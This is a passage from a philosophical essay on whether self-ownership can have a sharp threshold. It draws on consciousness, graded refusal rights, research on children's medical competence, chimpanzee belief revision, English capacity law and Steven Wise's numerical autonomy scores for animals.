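In his dissertation, Ebert compares consciousness to a light that is either on or off. Experience can be richer or poorer, and bats perceive by echolocation while people do not. But if there is any experience, somebody is having it, and Ebert thinks there is no halfway state between somebody and nobody. He also defines the capacity for consciousness so that it does not come in degrees. A woman in a dreamless sleep has it because she would be conscious if she woke. She also has it under a general anaesthetic, because her brain is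 intact and the drug is only blocking consciousness. An early fetus does not have it yet.

Ebert worries about a case in which an injury destroys the parts of a man's brain that produce experience, but surgeons could rebuild them. If the man keeps his capacity for consciousness because the damage is repairable, then the capacity seems to come in degrees after all, since repairs can be more or less extensive. Ebert is inclined to say that the man no longer exists and that the body has lost its full moral worth, but he admits he cannot entirely dispel the worry. It is also unclear how consciousness began in evolution or begins in a fetus, and whether it comes on all at once. Still, consciousness is the best candidate anyone has offered for a natural line, and even Floris and Timmer allow that there might be a sharp change there.

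Ebert (2022), in *New article, defending a novel account of full and equal moral status*, holds that killing a conscious animal is no less seriously wrong than killing you or me. But the account's threshold is in the wrong place for self-ownership. Like other accounts that start from the capacity to feel, it may protect Anna, Eve and a dog, but it cannot explain why David's refusal settles the matter and Anna's does not.

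### Whether ownership can take a small step

A defender of self-ownership who accepts that the line around agency is arbitrary might therefore borrow the moderate view, which fits many ordinary beliefs about growing up. An adult would have far more authority over her body than a four-year-old has over his, because they are far apart on the scale, but only slightly more than someone who is almost grown up.

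Sobel's view that some infringements matter less than others makes the idea of a small step in the strength of rights coherent. On that view, people may take a tennis racket without permission to save a life but may not take a kidney, and the owner still has real rights. A theory of this kind might hold that nobody may impose a harm on you merely to spare others a harm five times as great. Sobel varies the protection with the seriousness of the infringement, not with the owner's ability to reason, but once rights can differ in strength, a small difference makes sense too.

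Suppose the strength of a refusal is 1,000 times a person's autonomy until autonomy reaches 0.7, and stays at 700 from there on. Anna's refusal has a strength of 200, Ben's 500, and Clara's and David's 700. An operation that would save a life worth 500 may go ahead despite Anna's refusal, but not despite Clara's or David's. Ben's case is exactly balanced, which is roughly how a case like his feels. If the levelling-off point should have been at 0.69, Clara's and David's refusals each lose only 10, so the arbitrary choice of point makes little difference, and the two adults are still equal.

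But an operation that gave Clara sixty good years might be worth 800, and then the surgeon could perform it against her will. Few people who believe in self-ownership would accept that. Even people who reject Vallentyne's absolute ban on using one person to help others usually agree with him that a surgeon may not operate on a patient against her will for her own good.

As with graded strength, the theorist could let refusals grow stronger as a patient approaches the line, but without limit. If the benefit needed to override a refusal were 1 divided by the distance to 0.7, it would be 2 for Anna, 5 for Ben, 100 for someone at 0.69 and 1,000 for someone at 0.699. At 0.7 and above, no benefit would be enough. There would be no sudden jump from weak rights to absolute ones, and Ben could refuse a minor procedure that would do him 4 units of good, which seems right. For the life-saving operation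 worth 500, however, the surgeon could override everyone below 0.698, which is almost exactly the old threshold. And if the curve should have ended at 0.68, the surgeon would be operating on a patient at 0.69 who has an absolute right to refuse. As long as adults' refusals are final, the strength of a refusal has to go from limited to unlimited somewhere, and where it does so matters as much as a threshold would.

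Dividing ownership into separate rights, so that each cutoff controls less, helps more with some decisions than with others. A hospital can share control between a teenager and her parents by requiring both to agree to an optional procedure. A doctor who has time can also give a doubtful refusal partial effect by waiting and asking again. But when the teenager refuses an operation that would save her life and her parents consent, the surgeon must either operate or not, so one of the two answers has to prevail. Mistakes are also most serious in decisions of this kind.

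Full self-ownership therefore does not allow a moderate step at the cutoff, though weaker forms of ownership do. A defender of final authority for adults must justify a large difference in authority at the line, and the only reason found so far for putting the line in one region rather than another is that a patient must understand what she is refusing. The strength of that reason depends on how quickly and uniformly this understanding develops. If children came to understand refusal quickly and at a recognisable stage, the grey area would be narrow and contain few people, but if the understanding took ten years to form, or came at very different ages for different choices, the grey area would cover a large part of every childhood.

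## What is known about how reasoning develops and varies

Psychologists have tested how well children understand medical decisions since at least 1982, and other researchers have later tested teenagers, adults and chimpanzees. Their results bear on whether the understanding a patient needs to refuse an operation develops suddenly.

### What a step would look like

If the ability to reason arrived suddenly, a doctor who interviewed the same girl every month would find that she missed the point of most questions one month and answered nearly all of them properly the next. If he interviewed hundreds of children once each, their scores would form two clusters, with hardly anyone in between. Other tests of the same ability would sort the children in the same way. A jump that appears on only one questionnaire may come from how its questions are worded.

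Most researchers report average scores by age, which cannot show a step of this kind. If 100 children each came to understand operations overnight, 20 at nine, 20 at ten, and so on up to thirteen, the average would climb for years even though no child ever half understood. Only frequent tests of the same children could rule out a sudden change in each child.

An ability reaches a plateau when it no longer improves with age. This can happen without any sudden change, as when people grow gradually and stop around the end of their teens. People who have reached a plateau in an ability may still differ in it as much as they differ in height.

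### Deciding about treatment and research

In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, Weithorn and Campbell (1982) tested 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 on imagined medical decisions, using four legal standards of competence. The 14-year-olds did not differ from the adults. The nine-year-olds were worse at understanding the information and reasoning about it, but they chose treatments as sensibly as everyone else. So a nine-year-old may make a sensible choice without the understanding that seems to give an adult's refusal its authority. With an average of 24 people at each age, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the 14-year-olds and the adults. It also tested nobody between nine and fourteen, when the change took place.

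In *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (2014), Hein, Troost and colleagues interviewed 161 Dutch hospital patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible to join real medical studies. In this type of interview, which takes 15 to 20 minutes, a researcher explains the study and then scores how well the child understands it, reasons about it, sees what it would mean for him or her, and states a choice. Based on the interviews, 100 of the children were classed as competent and 61 as not. Competence was unlikely below age 9.6 and probable above 11.2, and the age that best separated the two groups was 10.4.

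This suggests a grey area of less than two years, but many children were on the unexpected side of it. The researchers' figures imply that about 19 of the 100 competent children were younger than 10.4 and about 10 of the other 61 were older, so age alone would misplace nearly one child in five. There is also no sign that the children fall into two clusters, since Hein and colleagues found that the four abilities formed a single continuum. Their interviews often disagreed with experts' judgments. A randomly chosen child whom the experts thought competent would have a higher interview score than a randomly chosen child whom they did not only about 78 per cent of the time. Other tests agree even less with adults' judgments. *Is the capacity to consent different from the capacity to refuse treatments* reports that Spanish researchers found no correlation between adolescents' results on a test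 of moral reasoning and how mature their parents and paediatricians thought they were.

In a later paper, *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) accept that nobody can derive a norm for competence from these data, because choosing a cut-off score is a value judgment. They also found that age explained most of the variation in competence, followed by intelligence, but that, surprisingly, the risk and complexity of the decision had no detectable effect. They suggest this is because children of a certain age have the abilities they need, and can use them on hard choices as well as easy ones if someone explains the choice well.

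If that is right, it counts against the proposal to give people authority over one kind of decision at a time, since a child who can decide about a harmless study could also decide about a risky one. But every decision in the sample was about joining research, so the finding may not extend to refusing a life-saving operation. Hein and colleagues also worry that an eleven-year-old may reason well from values she will not hold for long, and that their interview might not detect this.

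### Deciding under pressure

Families deciding whether to join a study usually have time to review the information and discuss it. Psychologists call thinking in such calm conditions cold cognition. They call thinking under stress, excitement or time pressure hot cognition, and a criminal case requires both kinds.

Grisso, Steinberg and colleagues (2003), in *Juveniles' Competence to Stand Trial*, compared 927 Americans aged 11 to 17 with 466 aged 18 to 24. About half were in juvenile detention or jail, and the rest lived in the same or similar communities. The researchers tested how well participants understood trials and could reason about a legal defence. Thirty per cent of those aged 11 to 13 were seriously impaired in understanding, reasoning or both, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 14 and 15, and 12 per cent of both the 16- and 17-year-olds and the young adults.

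These results level off at about 16, two years later than Weithorn and Campbell's might suggest. But "seriously impaired" here means scoring at least 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) below the average for adults whom the test's designers presumed competent. About 7 per cent of people in a bell-shaped distribution score that low, as did 7 per cent of the young adults on understanding. A stricter or looser cut-off would have changed the percentages at every age. The test therefore identifies people who did worse than most adults, without establishing whether they were unfit to be tried.

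Intelligence also made a large difference. More than half of the 11- to 13-year-olds with an IQ between 60 and 74 were seriously impaired, as were about 40 per cent of the 14- and 15-year-olds in that range. The researchers excluded 24 people with an IQ below 60 because one of their measures had no norms for them, so the study does not cover the people whose authority over themselves is most in doubt.

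Grisso and colleagues also asked participants what an imagined suspect should do. About half of the youngest group thought the suspect's best choice was to confess, compared with a fifth of the young adults. When the prosecutor offered a reduced charge in return for a guilty plea and testimony against others, 74 per cent of the youngest group and 50 per cent of the young adults recommended accepting. Younger participants were more inclined to go along with people in authority. This matters especially for consent, since a child may fully understand a doctor's request and agree to it only because a doctor is asking.

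Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, measured cold and hot cognition in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. For cold cognition, they combined tests of memory and verbal fluency. For hot cognition, which they call psychosocial maturity, they tested whether people resisted their friends' influence, waited for a larger reward, learned to avoid bad bets and paused before starting a puzzle. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity did so only after 18, a difference the researchers call a "maturity gap."

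The economist James Heckman (2023) gives the results for each country in lecture slides with the same title. Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 to about 16 and then levelled off in every country except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity rose steadily with age in seven countries, levelled off during the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and had no significant connection with age in Jordan and Kenya.

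A threshold theorist looking for a natural boundary could therefore use the first set of curves if self-ownership requires only the ability to think clearly in calm conditions, since that ability develops in the same pattern in ten of the eleven countries. If self-ownership also requires the ability to resist friends, fear or temptation, there may be no natural boundary, or a different one in each country. Icenogle and colleagues had expected such variation because cultures differ in how much self-control they demand of young people. The first set of curves is also less relevant to the philosophical question than it seems, because repeating a string of digits backwards is useful practice for keeping several risks in mind but doesn't require weighing reasons.

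### One curve or several

The largest of these studies is about executive function, the abilities people use to keep working towards a goal, such as holding back an impulse, keeping information in mind and planning. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 23 measures of performance. It fitted flexible curves to the data, whereas earlier researchers had often assumed that growth follows a straight line or a simple curve. Twenty of the 23 measures showed a clear effect of age, with much the same shape. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and slowly between 15 and 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. Accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year between 10 and 15 but by only 0.02 a year after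 18.

These curves show growth slowing without a sudden jump, but the method would have smoothed out any jump. Two of the datasets followed the same people over time, but they averaged only three or four visits each, too few to distinguish a child who changed in a month from one who changed over two years. So the study gives good evidence about when growth slows down, but little about whether individual children grow in jumps.

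It also bears on whether different abilities mature together. On average, scores on the other tests accounted for about three-quarters of the effect of age on any one measure, which suggests that a shared process drives most of the improvement. But a single general ability explained only about 22 per cent of the differences in people's scores. Abilities may therefore improve on much the same timetable even if someone who is excellent at planning remains poor at resisting impulses.

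Other researchers have found less unity. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, a study that followed Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18, reports that holding back impulses, switching between tasks and updating memory were three separate abilities from 11 to about 15, after which the first two merged. This is the closest the research comes to a possibility Floris and Timmer mention, that developing abilities might suddenly "click" together into something new. But the merger means only that people who did well on one of the two kinds of test now tended to do well on the other. It does not show that fifteen-year-olds could do something they could not do a year earlier.

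Planning may also take longer to develop than other abilities. *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions in late adolescence* cites a review of earlier studies in which planning and verbal fluency kept improving into early adulthood, and *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* puts the peak of cognitive ability in the thirties or later. Both conflict with a plateau at 18 to 20. Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different abilities, since those that depend on accumulated knowledge could well peak in the thirties.

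Bodies develop at different speeds too, and this affects some mental abilities more than others. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* compared adolescents of the same age whose skeletons had matured at different rates. Those with more mature skeletons had better working memory and thought faster, while verbal ability depended on calendar age. A patient needs both vocabulary and working memory to follow a surgeon's explanation, so two girls born on the same day could be ready to refuse an operation at different times.

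### Adults on good days and bad days

Averages for adults also hide large differences. One in eight young adults in Grisso and colleagues' study was seriously impaired by the standard applied to the children, and impairment was more common among those in jail.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a well-known interview for adult patients, assesses competence for one treatment at a time rather than in general, so the same person can score well when asked about a hip operation and badly when asked about chemotherapy. The interviewer scores understanding out of 6, appreciation (seeing how the facts apply to oneself) out of 4, reasoning out of 8 and expressing a choice out of 2. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the manual provides no total score or definite threshold, although some researchers have proposed cut-offs.

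Adding up the scores can hide a serious failure in one ability. A man may understand everything about gangrene and still insist that his own black toes are merely dirty. He would have full marks for understanding and almost none for appreciation, and high marks elsewhere would not make up for that. Hein and colleagues note that, in the literature on adults, failing on one of the four abilities may be enough for a finding of incompetence. A single autonomy score would not show this difference, since two patients could both score 0.7 when only one of them recognized that he was ill.

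Capacity can also change within hours or days. Delirium, the confusion that often accompanies acute illness, tends to come and go, so a patient who cannot follow a question at midnight may discuss his operation sensibly after breakfast. Dementia usually worsens over years, but people who have it can be much clearer on some days than on others. Capacity also depends on the help a person gets. A woman with early dementia may lose track when a doctor reads out five risks but manage well with a written list. A man with a mild intellectual disability may not understand a hospital leaflet but may understand the same facts from pictures, short sentences and a second conversation.

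Someone who believes in a threshold has to decide which of these performances counts. The best choice is probably what a person can do at a good time and with reasonable help, since the threshold view depends on having a capacity, not on using it at every moment. A surgeon who can wait until morning has no good reason to rely on the patient's answers at midnight. But "reasonable help" is no more exact than "enough reason". If a patient can explain her choice only when her daughter prompts her, it is hard to tell whether the daughter is helping her use an ability or making up for one she lacks. And if one person's score can move by 0.1 between evening and morning, it makes little sense to treat two people differently because one scores 0.70 and the other 0.69.

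### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The step might lie between species instead of within childhood. Many philosophers hold that other animals can solve problems and choose between options, but that only human beings can judge their own reasons. Judging one's own reasons is the most demanding of the four abilities that people call reason, and if no other animal could do it to any degree, it would be the best candidate for a difference in kind.

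Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda revise their choices according to the strength of the evidence. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*, they ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees. They hid food in one of several containers and gave the animals clues about where it was, either strong (seeing the food) or weak (hearing something rattle). After a chimpanzee had chosen, the researchers gave it another clue and let it choose again. The animals kept to their first choice when the new clue was weaker and changed their minds when it was stronger.

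An animal could do this without thinking about evidence, by going wherever food seems likelier. A further experiment with 22 chimpanzees, described in the conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), makes that explanation harder to accept. Each animal saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then revealed a screen, which in some trials had a picture of an apple glued to it and in others was transparent. Chimpanzees switched to the other place significantly more often after seeing the picture. The researchers got the same result with sounds. If a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, it was more likely to switch when the experimenter pulled out a stone, which could have made the noise, than a leaf.

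The stone removes the reason for choosing the first box but is not evidence that the food is in the other. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate" evidence, meaning they think about their own grounds for a belief. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds and did not take part, agrees that the animals have a complex awareness but leaves open what their reflection consists of, since they have no language to express a thought like "it rattled, so it is probably an apple".

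A sceptic could say that the chimpanzees were thinking about the boxes and not about their own reasons. An animal that keeps track of what causes noises would expect less food in the box after seeing the stone, but not after seeing the leaf. It would not need to think of the rattle as its reason for choosing. The experiments also concern beliefs, while the philosophical claim is about actions too. A chimpanzee can stop believing there is an apple in the box without asking whether wanting an apple is a good reason to reach for it, the way a patient may ask whether her fear of needles is a good reason for what she does.

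Hanna Schleihauf thinks humans are special because of a social ability. "We give and ask for reasons," she told Scientific American. That fits Hoppe's view that rights belong to beings who can argue with one another. The conference abstract suggests that the beginnings of this ability may be older than humanity, since chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only a competitor had evidence than when only they did, though this was statistically the weakest of the results. But even if only humans can argue about reasons, children learn to do so gradually. Toddlers ask why, four-year-olds say "because", and teenagers may argue for hours. A difference between species would not show when a child argues well enough to own herself.

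### What a plateau can justify

Without evidence of a sudden jump in reasoning ability, a defender of the threshold might put the line where cognitive capacity levels off, which is at about 16 in most countries. Perhaps people own themselves once they reach that level of capacity.

The plateau is an average, and if everyone had to reason as well as the average adult, roughly half of all adults would not own themselves. The required level has to be much lower, and then many children reach it. Grisso and colleagues used a standard met by 88 per cent of young adults and 70 per cent of 11- to 13-year-olds. This supports Franklin-Hall's similar claim about adolescents, and suggests that it may hold for many younger children too. Children's abilities are still growing fast when they pass a standard that nearly all adults meet, and nobody has found anything special about the curve at that point.

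A deeper difficulty is that the age at which reasoning stops improving does not show whether it has improved enough for self-ownership. Suppose a population's reasoning improved steadily until the age of sixty. We would not conclude that its forty-year-olds did not own their bodies, since they would understand operations as well as people do now. In another population, reasoning might stop improving at the level of Anna, who is four. Its adults would all have reached a plateau, but none of them could understand the operations they were refusing. Both plateaus would be the wrong place to draw the line, but we can recognise this only if we already have a view about what a self-owner must be able to do.

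A plateau still limits how late the line can come. If 16-year-olds think as clearly as 25-year-olds, clear thinking cannot be the reason for overruling one and not the other. Anyone who wants a higher age has to appeal to something else, such as psychosocial maturity or Franklin-Hall's argument about stages of life. But the plateau does not limit how early the line can come, because people may have enough reason long before they stop gaining more. It is also a plateau only in the effect of age, so it does not make Clara and David equal, and two people can differ as much at forty as they did at twenty.

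A measurement can support a line only when combined with a moral judgment about what to measure. Suppose a patient's refusal is final when the patient understands what the surgeon will do and what will happen without the surgery. The studies of medical decisions then suggest that most children reach this point between nine and fourteen, at least when they have time and a good explanation. Ben, at fourteen, would be near the end of this grey area, so an autonomy score of 0.5 may be unfair to him.

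But a girl refusing a life-saving operation is under more pressure than someone calmly deciding whether to join a study. She is in pain, her parents are pleading with her, and the surgeon needs an answer today. By fourteen she may understand the choice as well as an adult but be more easily swayed by fear. A test of psychosocial maturity could not settle whether that deprives her refusal of its authority, since surgeons have to accept refusals from frightened adults too.

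## How a line is fixed in practice, and who may fix it

Surgeons, banks considering loans, police officers who find runaways, and officials drawing up electoral rolls cannot wait for philosophers to agree on how much reason is enough. They need a rule, and any rule will sometimes overrule people who are able to decide or defer to people who are not. Rules also differ in who applies them and in what people can do if they think they were misjudged.

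### A fixed age

Locke left the exact age of freedom to the law of each country. In England, he noted (section 59), the law supposed people capable of knowing it at twenty-one, "and in some cases sooner". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* entry, defenders of an age limit treat age as a stand-in for the abilities that matter. There may be no important difference between someone a month short of eighteen and someone a month past it, but on this view any threshold has that drawback.

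An age threshold disadvantages capable young people, so a critic will ask why the state does not test everyone instead. The entry answers that testing a whole population would be an enormous task, that people would have to agree on what to test, that the test might be biased against some groups, and that officials could misuse it for their own ends. It treats these problems as insurmountable, but it also reports the reply that the state should bear the burden of testing, because relying on age risks denying people their rights.

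Age limits work best for voting. A seventeen-year-old who would vote sensibly loses a tiny share in a collective decision, and only briefly. Tests for voters have a terrible record. In the American South, white registrars used literacy tests to keep Black citizens off the rolls, often by asking them to interpret a passage of the constitution and then rejecting the answer. Congress suspended the tests in 1965.

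English contract law reduces the harm from mistakes. Someone under eighteen can usually enforce a contract against an adult, but the adult cannot enforce it against them, except in cases such as the purchase of necessities. A foolish sixteen-year-old can therefore get out of a bad deal, though a shrewd one may find that some people will not do business with her. This is possible because most contracts, unlike operations, can be undone.

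A legal system may also set different ages for different purposes. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), a House of Lords ruling on children and contraception, Lord Scarman cited several ages listed by the jurist William Blackstone. In Blackstone's time a boy could take the oath of allegiance at twelve and consent to marriage at fourteen, but did not come fully of age until twenty-one. The encyclopedia adds that the ages should be consistent, so that a country does not let young people choose to die in its army while denying them the right to refuse medical treatment.

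Legal age limits don't simply rise with the difficulty of the decision. In England, people can consent to surgery at sixteen, and in July 2025 the British government announced that it would lower the voting age to sixteen. But Parliament had recently raised the minimum age of marriage from sixteen to eighteen. This difference would be hard to defend if the limits were based on how well people reason. The higher marriage age makes more sense as protection against pressure, since relatives sometimes force teenagers to marry, whereas a secret ballot makes it hard to force anyone's vote.

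A fixed age limit allows no individual appeals. This prevents favouritism, but it also means that a fifteen-year-old who understands her operation perfectly has no way to prove it.

### Testing the person

The Gillick case was about whether a girl under sixteen should have a chance to prove that she was competent to consent to contraceptive treatment. In 1980 the British health department issued guidance implying that doctors could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under sixteen without their parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, asked the courts to declare this unlawful. She won in the Court of Appeal but lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Lord Fraser thought it verged on the absurd to say that a fifteen-year-old could not validly agree to have a broken arm set. He held that a girl can consent to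 contraceptive treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to know what it involves.

Lord Scarman went further, arguing that parents have authority over children only because children need protection, and that this authority ends once a child can make up her own mind about the matter in question. The Court of Appeal had preferred a limit of sixteen for the sake of certainty. Scarman objected that this imposed "fixed limits where nature knows only a continuous process". If people want certainty, he said, Parliament should provide it after a full inquiry, since judges see only the evidence that the parties bring. His description of growing up fits research on child development, which has found no sudden jump.

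However, the ruling leaves the decision to whichever doctor the girl consults. If he thinks her too immature, she can look for another doctor, but a court is little use to her. Fraser pointed out that proceedings are slow and expensive and would reveal the consultation to her parents.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives adults better protection. It covers people aged sixteen and over in England and Wales, and requires everyone to assume that a person can decide unless someone establishes otherwise. Before concluding that he cannot, they must take all practicable steps to help him decide. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. The test applies to each matter separately, and nobody may infer incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance.

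Arithmetic supports the presumption. Suppose a test of understanding gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and 80 of 100 thirteen-year-olds understand the operation they face. Letting none of them decide would wrongly overrule 80, letting all of them decide would wrongly defer to 20, and testing them would produce about 10 mistakes. If 990 of 1,000 adults understand, the test would wrongly fail 99 of the 990 and correctly fail 9 of the other 10, so more than nine in ten of the adults who failed would be competent. It therefore makes sense to test adults only when there is a particular reason to doubt their understanding.

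Under the Act, an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* gives a reason for this rule. People who say that children lack reason may mean that children choose badly, or that they cannot yet make choices that are really their own. Plenty of adults choose badly too, so Schapiro thinks only the second meaning can justify authority over children without also justifying it over foolish adults. This helps explain why David's refusal binds a surgeon who thinks it a mistake, but it is still hard to tell when a choice has become someone's own.

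People can also challenge findings under the Act. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* mentions informal meetings and complaints procedures. A specialist court can also settle disputes. If a person has no family or friends to speak for them, an independent advocate must take part in decisions about serious medical treatment or a long stay in a care home.

### Whether riskier choices need more reason

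English law presumes capacity from sixteen, and younger patients have to show it. ABDO's *Gillick Competence*, guidance from a British opticians' association, says that how much a child must understand depends on how serious the decision is. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view for all patients in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that the worse a choice seems likely to turn out compared with the alternatives, the more competence it requires. The same patient could therefore be competent to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it.

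Critics, including the philosopher Mark Wicclair, object to this asymmetry. A patient uses the same facts and the same ability to weigh them whether she says yes or no. If doctors require more competence whenever they think a choice is bad, they can overrule almost any refusal by calling the patient incompetent, which the rule about unwise decisions forbids.

English courts reached a similar asymmetry by another route. In 1992 the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a sixteen-year-old girl with anorexia against her wishes. By statute her consent was as valid as an adult's, but the judges held that this did not give her a veto. The ruling reverses the order in which people would naturally acquire the rights of self-ownership, since refusing usually takes less reason than consenting. The courts would let Ben, at fourteen, authorise an operation if he understood it but would not always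 let him stop one. This arrangement mainly helps willing patients get treatment, so it protects self-ownership much less than it seems to.

A better way to take risk into account is to require doctors to be surer of their judgment when more is at stake, without requiring the patient to be more capable. They can hold a second conversation, bring in another assessor or wait until morning. This approach also fits the finding by Hein and colleagues that the risk of a decision made no detectable difference to children's competence. The same care applies whether the danger lies in accepting treatment or refusing it. It does not help when the doctors have asked every question and still disagree.

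### Legal capacity for everyone, with support

Some disability campaigners want to abolish such tests. Article 12 of the 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to exercise them, for instance by signing a lease. States must give disabled people the support they may need to use that capacity.

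In its first General Comment, in 2014, the committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article to mean that states may not take away legal capacity because someone's mental capacity is poor, and that they must replace guardians who decide for people with supporters who help people decide. It rejected tests like the one in the English Act because officials apply them mainly to disabled people, and because using them presumes that officials can accurately assess the inner workings of a human mind. Carter's objection to assessing people's inner capacities is similar, but he allows a check on whether someone reaches the minimum.

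This greatly helps Frank, the man with a mild intellectual disability, who might manage a loan if someone explained it plainly. Giving Eve a vote would do no harm. But people with legal capacity are bound by what they sign, so if Eve had full capacity, a swindler could hold her to a contract. States would then have to protect her in ways that do not depend on her disability, for example by cancelling any bargain in which one party exploited the other.

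Medical decisions are harder, because a patient may be in a coma and express no preference, or may be delirious and clearly express a preference to climb out of a window. The committee says that when nobody can discover what a person wants, even after great effort, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences. This improves on asking only what would be good for the patient, and it resembles Leung's view that one should do what an unreachable person would want. But somebody still has to judge that the person is unreachable, which is very close to testing capacity. Canada ratified the convention while reserving the right to keep substitute decision-makers in appropriate circumstances.

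The encyclopedia raises a related objection to a proposal by Howard Cohen, who thinks children should have adult rights and borrow the abilities they lack from advisers. If the child must follow the advice, the adviser is in charge. If she may ignore it, she still lacks the ability that the adviser was meant to supply, and if she can tell good advice from bad, she hardly needs an adviser. This last conclusion doesn't follow, since many adults can recognise a sensible explanation that they could not have worked out themselves. But the objection does succeed for someone like Eve, who cannot follow any explanation.

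The convention does require safeguards against supporters who have a conflict of interest or put pressure on the people they support, and regular review by an independent body. Both matter a great deal because this method gives power to whoever does the explaining.

### Leaving home

In *Children and Rights*, a Mises Daily extract from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argues that setting the line at any particular age would be completely arbitrary. He leaves the decision to the child alone, who gains full rights of self-ownership by demonstrating that he has them, which he does by leaving home. Parents may try to persuade a runaway to come back, but Rothbard considers forcing him to return enslavement, whatever his age.

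English judges once followed a milder version of this rule. According to Scarman, a court would refuse a father's request for the return of a child who had left home if the child did not want to go back and had reached the "age of discretion", which came to be fourteen for boys and sixteen for girls. Rothbard in effect removes the minimum age.

The minimum age did more than the act of leaving home to screen out children who cannot yet reason well, though, because leaving takes little more than the will to go and the ability to walk. An angry toddler can do it, while a brilliant girl who cannot walk may not be able to. The test also counts against children who are happy at home, since a thoughtful seventeen-year-old who loves her parents and stays with them never passes it. Rothbard bases their authority over her partly on their ownership of the house, which entitles them to set rules for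 anyone living there. Ownership would justify a ban on loud music, but it would not entitle parents to consent to surgery on their daughter, since landlords also own houses and may not consent to surgery on their tenants.

Rothbard also holds that the law should not compel parents to feed their children. A nine-year-old might then leave home because his parents don't feed him, and his leaving would not show how well he can reason.

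Desyllas argues in *Why Libertarians Mistakenly Think Parental Authority is a Homesteaded Property Right* that libertarians make this mistake because they deny that parents have duties to their children. Someone who must rescue a person he has pushed into a lake may do so even if she panics and fights him off, and parents may likewise override their child's wishes until he is a self-sufficient adult. This explains why they may bring back a runaway toddler. But self-sufficiency comes in degrees too, and many sick or elderly adults depend on others without losing the right to refuse treatment.

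### A number for animals

The American lawyer Steven Wise, who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, proposed a numerical threshold for legal personhood. He held that a being has "practical autonomy" if it can desire something, act intentionally to get it, and have some sense that it is the one who wants it. According to Salon's review of *Drawing the Line* (2002), Wise scored animals from 0.0, for mere machines that respond to stimuli, to 1.0, for full autonomy, and argued that any animal above 0.70 should be a legal person with at least some rights. Elephants, parrots, dolphins and great apes scored above that threshold. Honeybees scored 0.59. Dogs scored 0.68, partly because few researchers had formally studied their intelligence.

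So the scores measure the quality of the evidence as well as the animals' abilities. In *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals*, Wise says that we can be more confident that an animal has practical autonomy the more closely it behaves like us and is related to us. His cutoff is therefore partly a standard of proof, like a jury's. This makes it easier to defend than a threshold of ability, because it doesn't imply that something happens in an animal's mind at 0.70. But a dog could then become a person because someone funded more research on dogs, without any change in the dog's abilities.

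Wise set the cutoff for basic rights below certainty as a precaution, because he thought that treating an autonomous being as a thing is the most terrible injustice. *A law for the jungle* (Wise, 2002) sorts animals into four categories. Animals that clearly have practical autonomy qualify for basic rights, and so do the strongest of the doubtful cases, such as African grey parrots. Another category, which probably includes the great majority of animals, is for those we know too little about to decide. Wise does not extend the precaution to them, although a principle for cases of ignorance ought to apply most where ignorance is greatest.

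The rights Wise proposed were modest. A qualifying animal would have the same right to bodily integrity as a three-year-old child, so nobody could eat it or experiment on it. He pointed out that a person with a profound intellectual disability can also have this claim without the power to waive it. Because the right only adds protection, caution does not carry the danger here that it does with a patient's refusal.

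According to Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes*, the legal scholars Richard Posner and Richard Epstein see no good reason to measure rights by intelligence, and Epstein recalls Jeremy Bentham's question of whether animals can suffer. Wise largely agreed, but he based his case on autonomy because he thought judges based basic rights on autonomy and considered suffering irrelevant to them.

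Judges have mostly declined to apply his test. His organisation asked courts, on behalf of captive animals, for habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Nautilus' *Attorney for the Animals, Your Honor* (2024), written after his death, discusses whether being a person depends on what someone can think, feel and do, or on the category into which they were born. The courts have decided by category, and New York's highest court turned down the cases of the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko in 2018 and of an elephant named Happy in 2022. In the earlier case Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the outcome but wrote of a chimpanzee that "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing".

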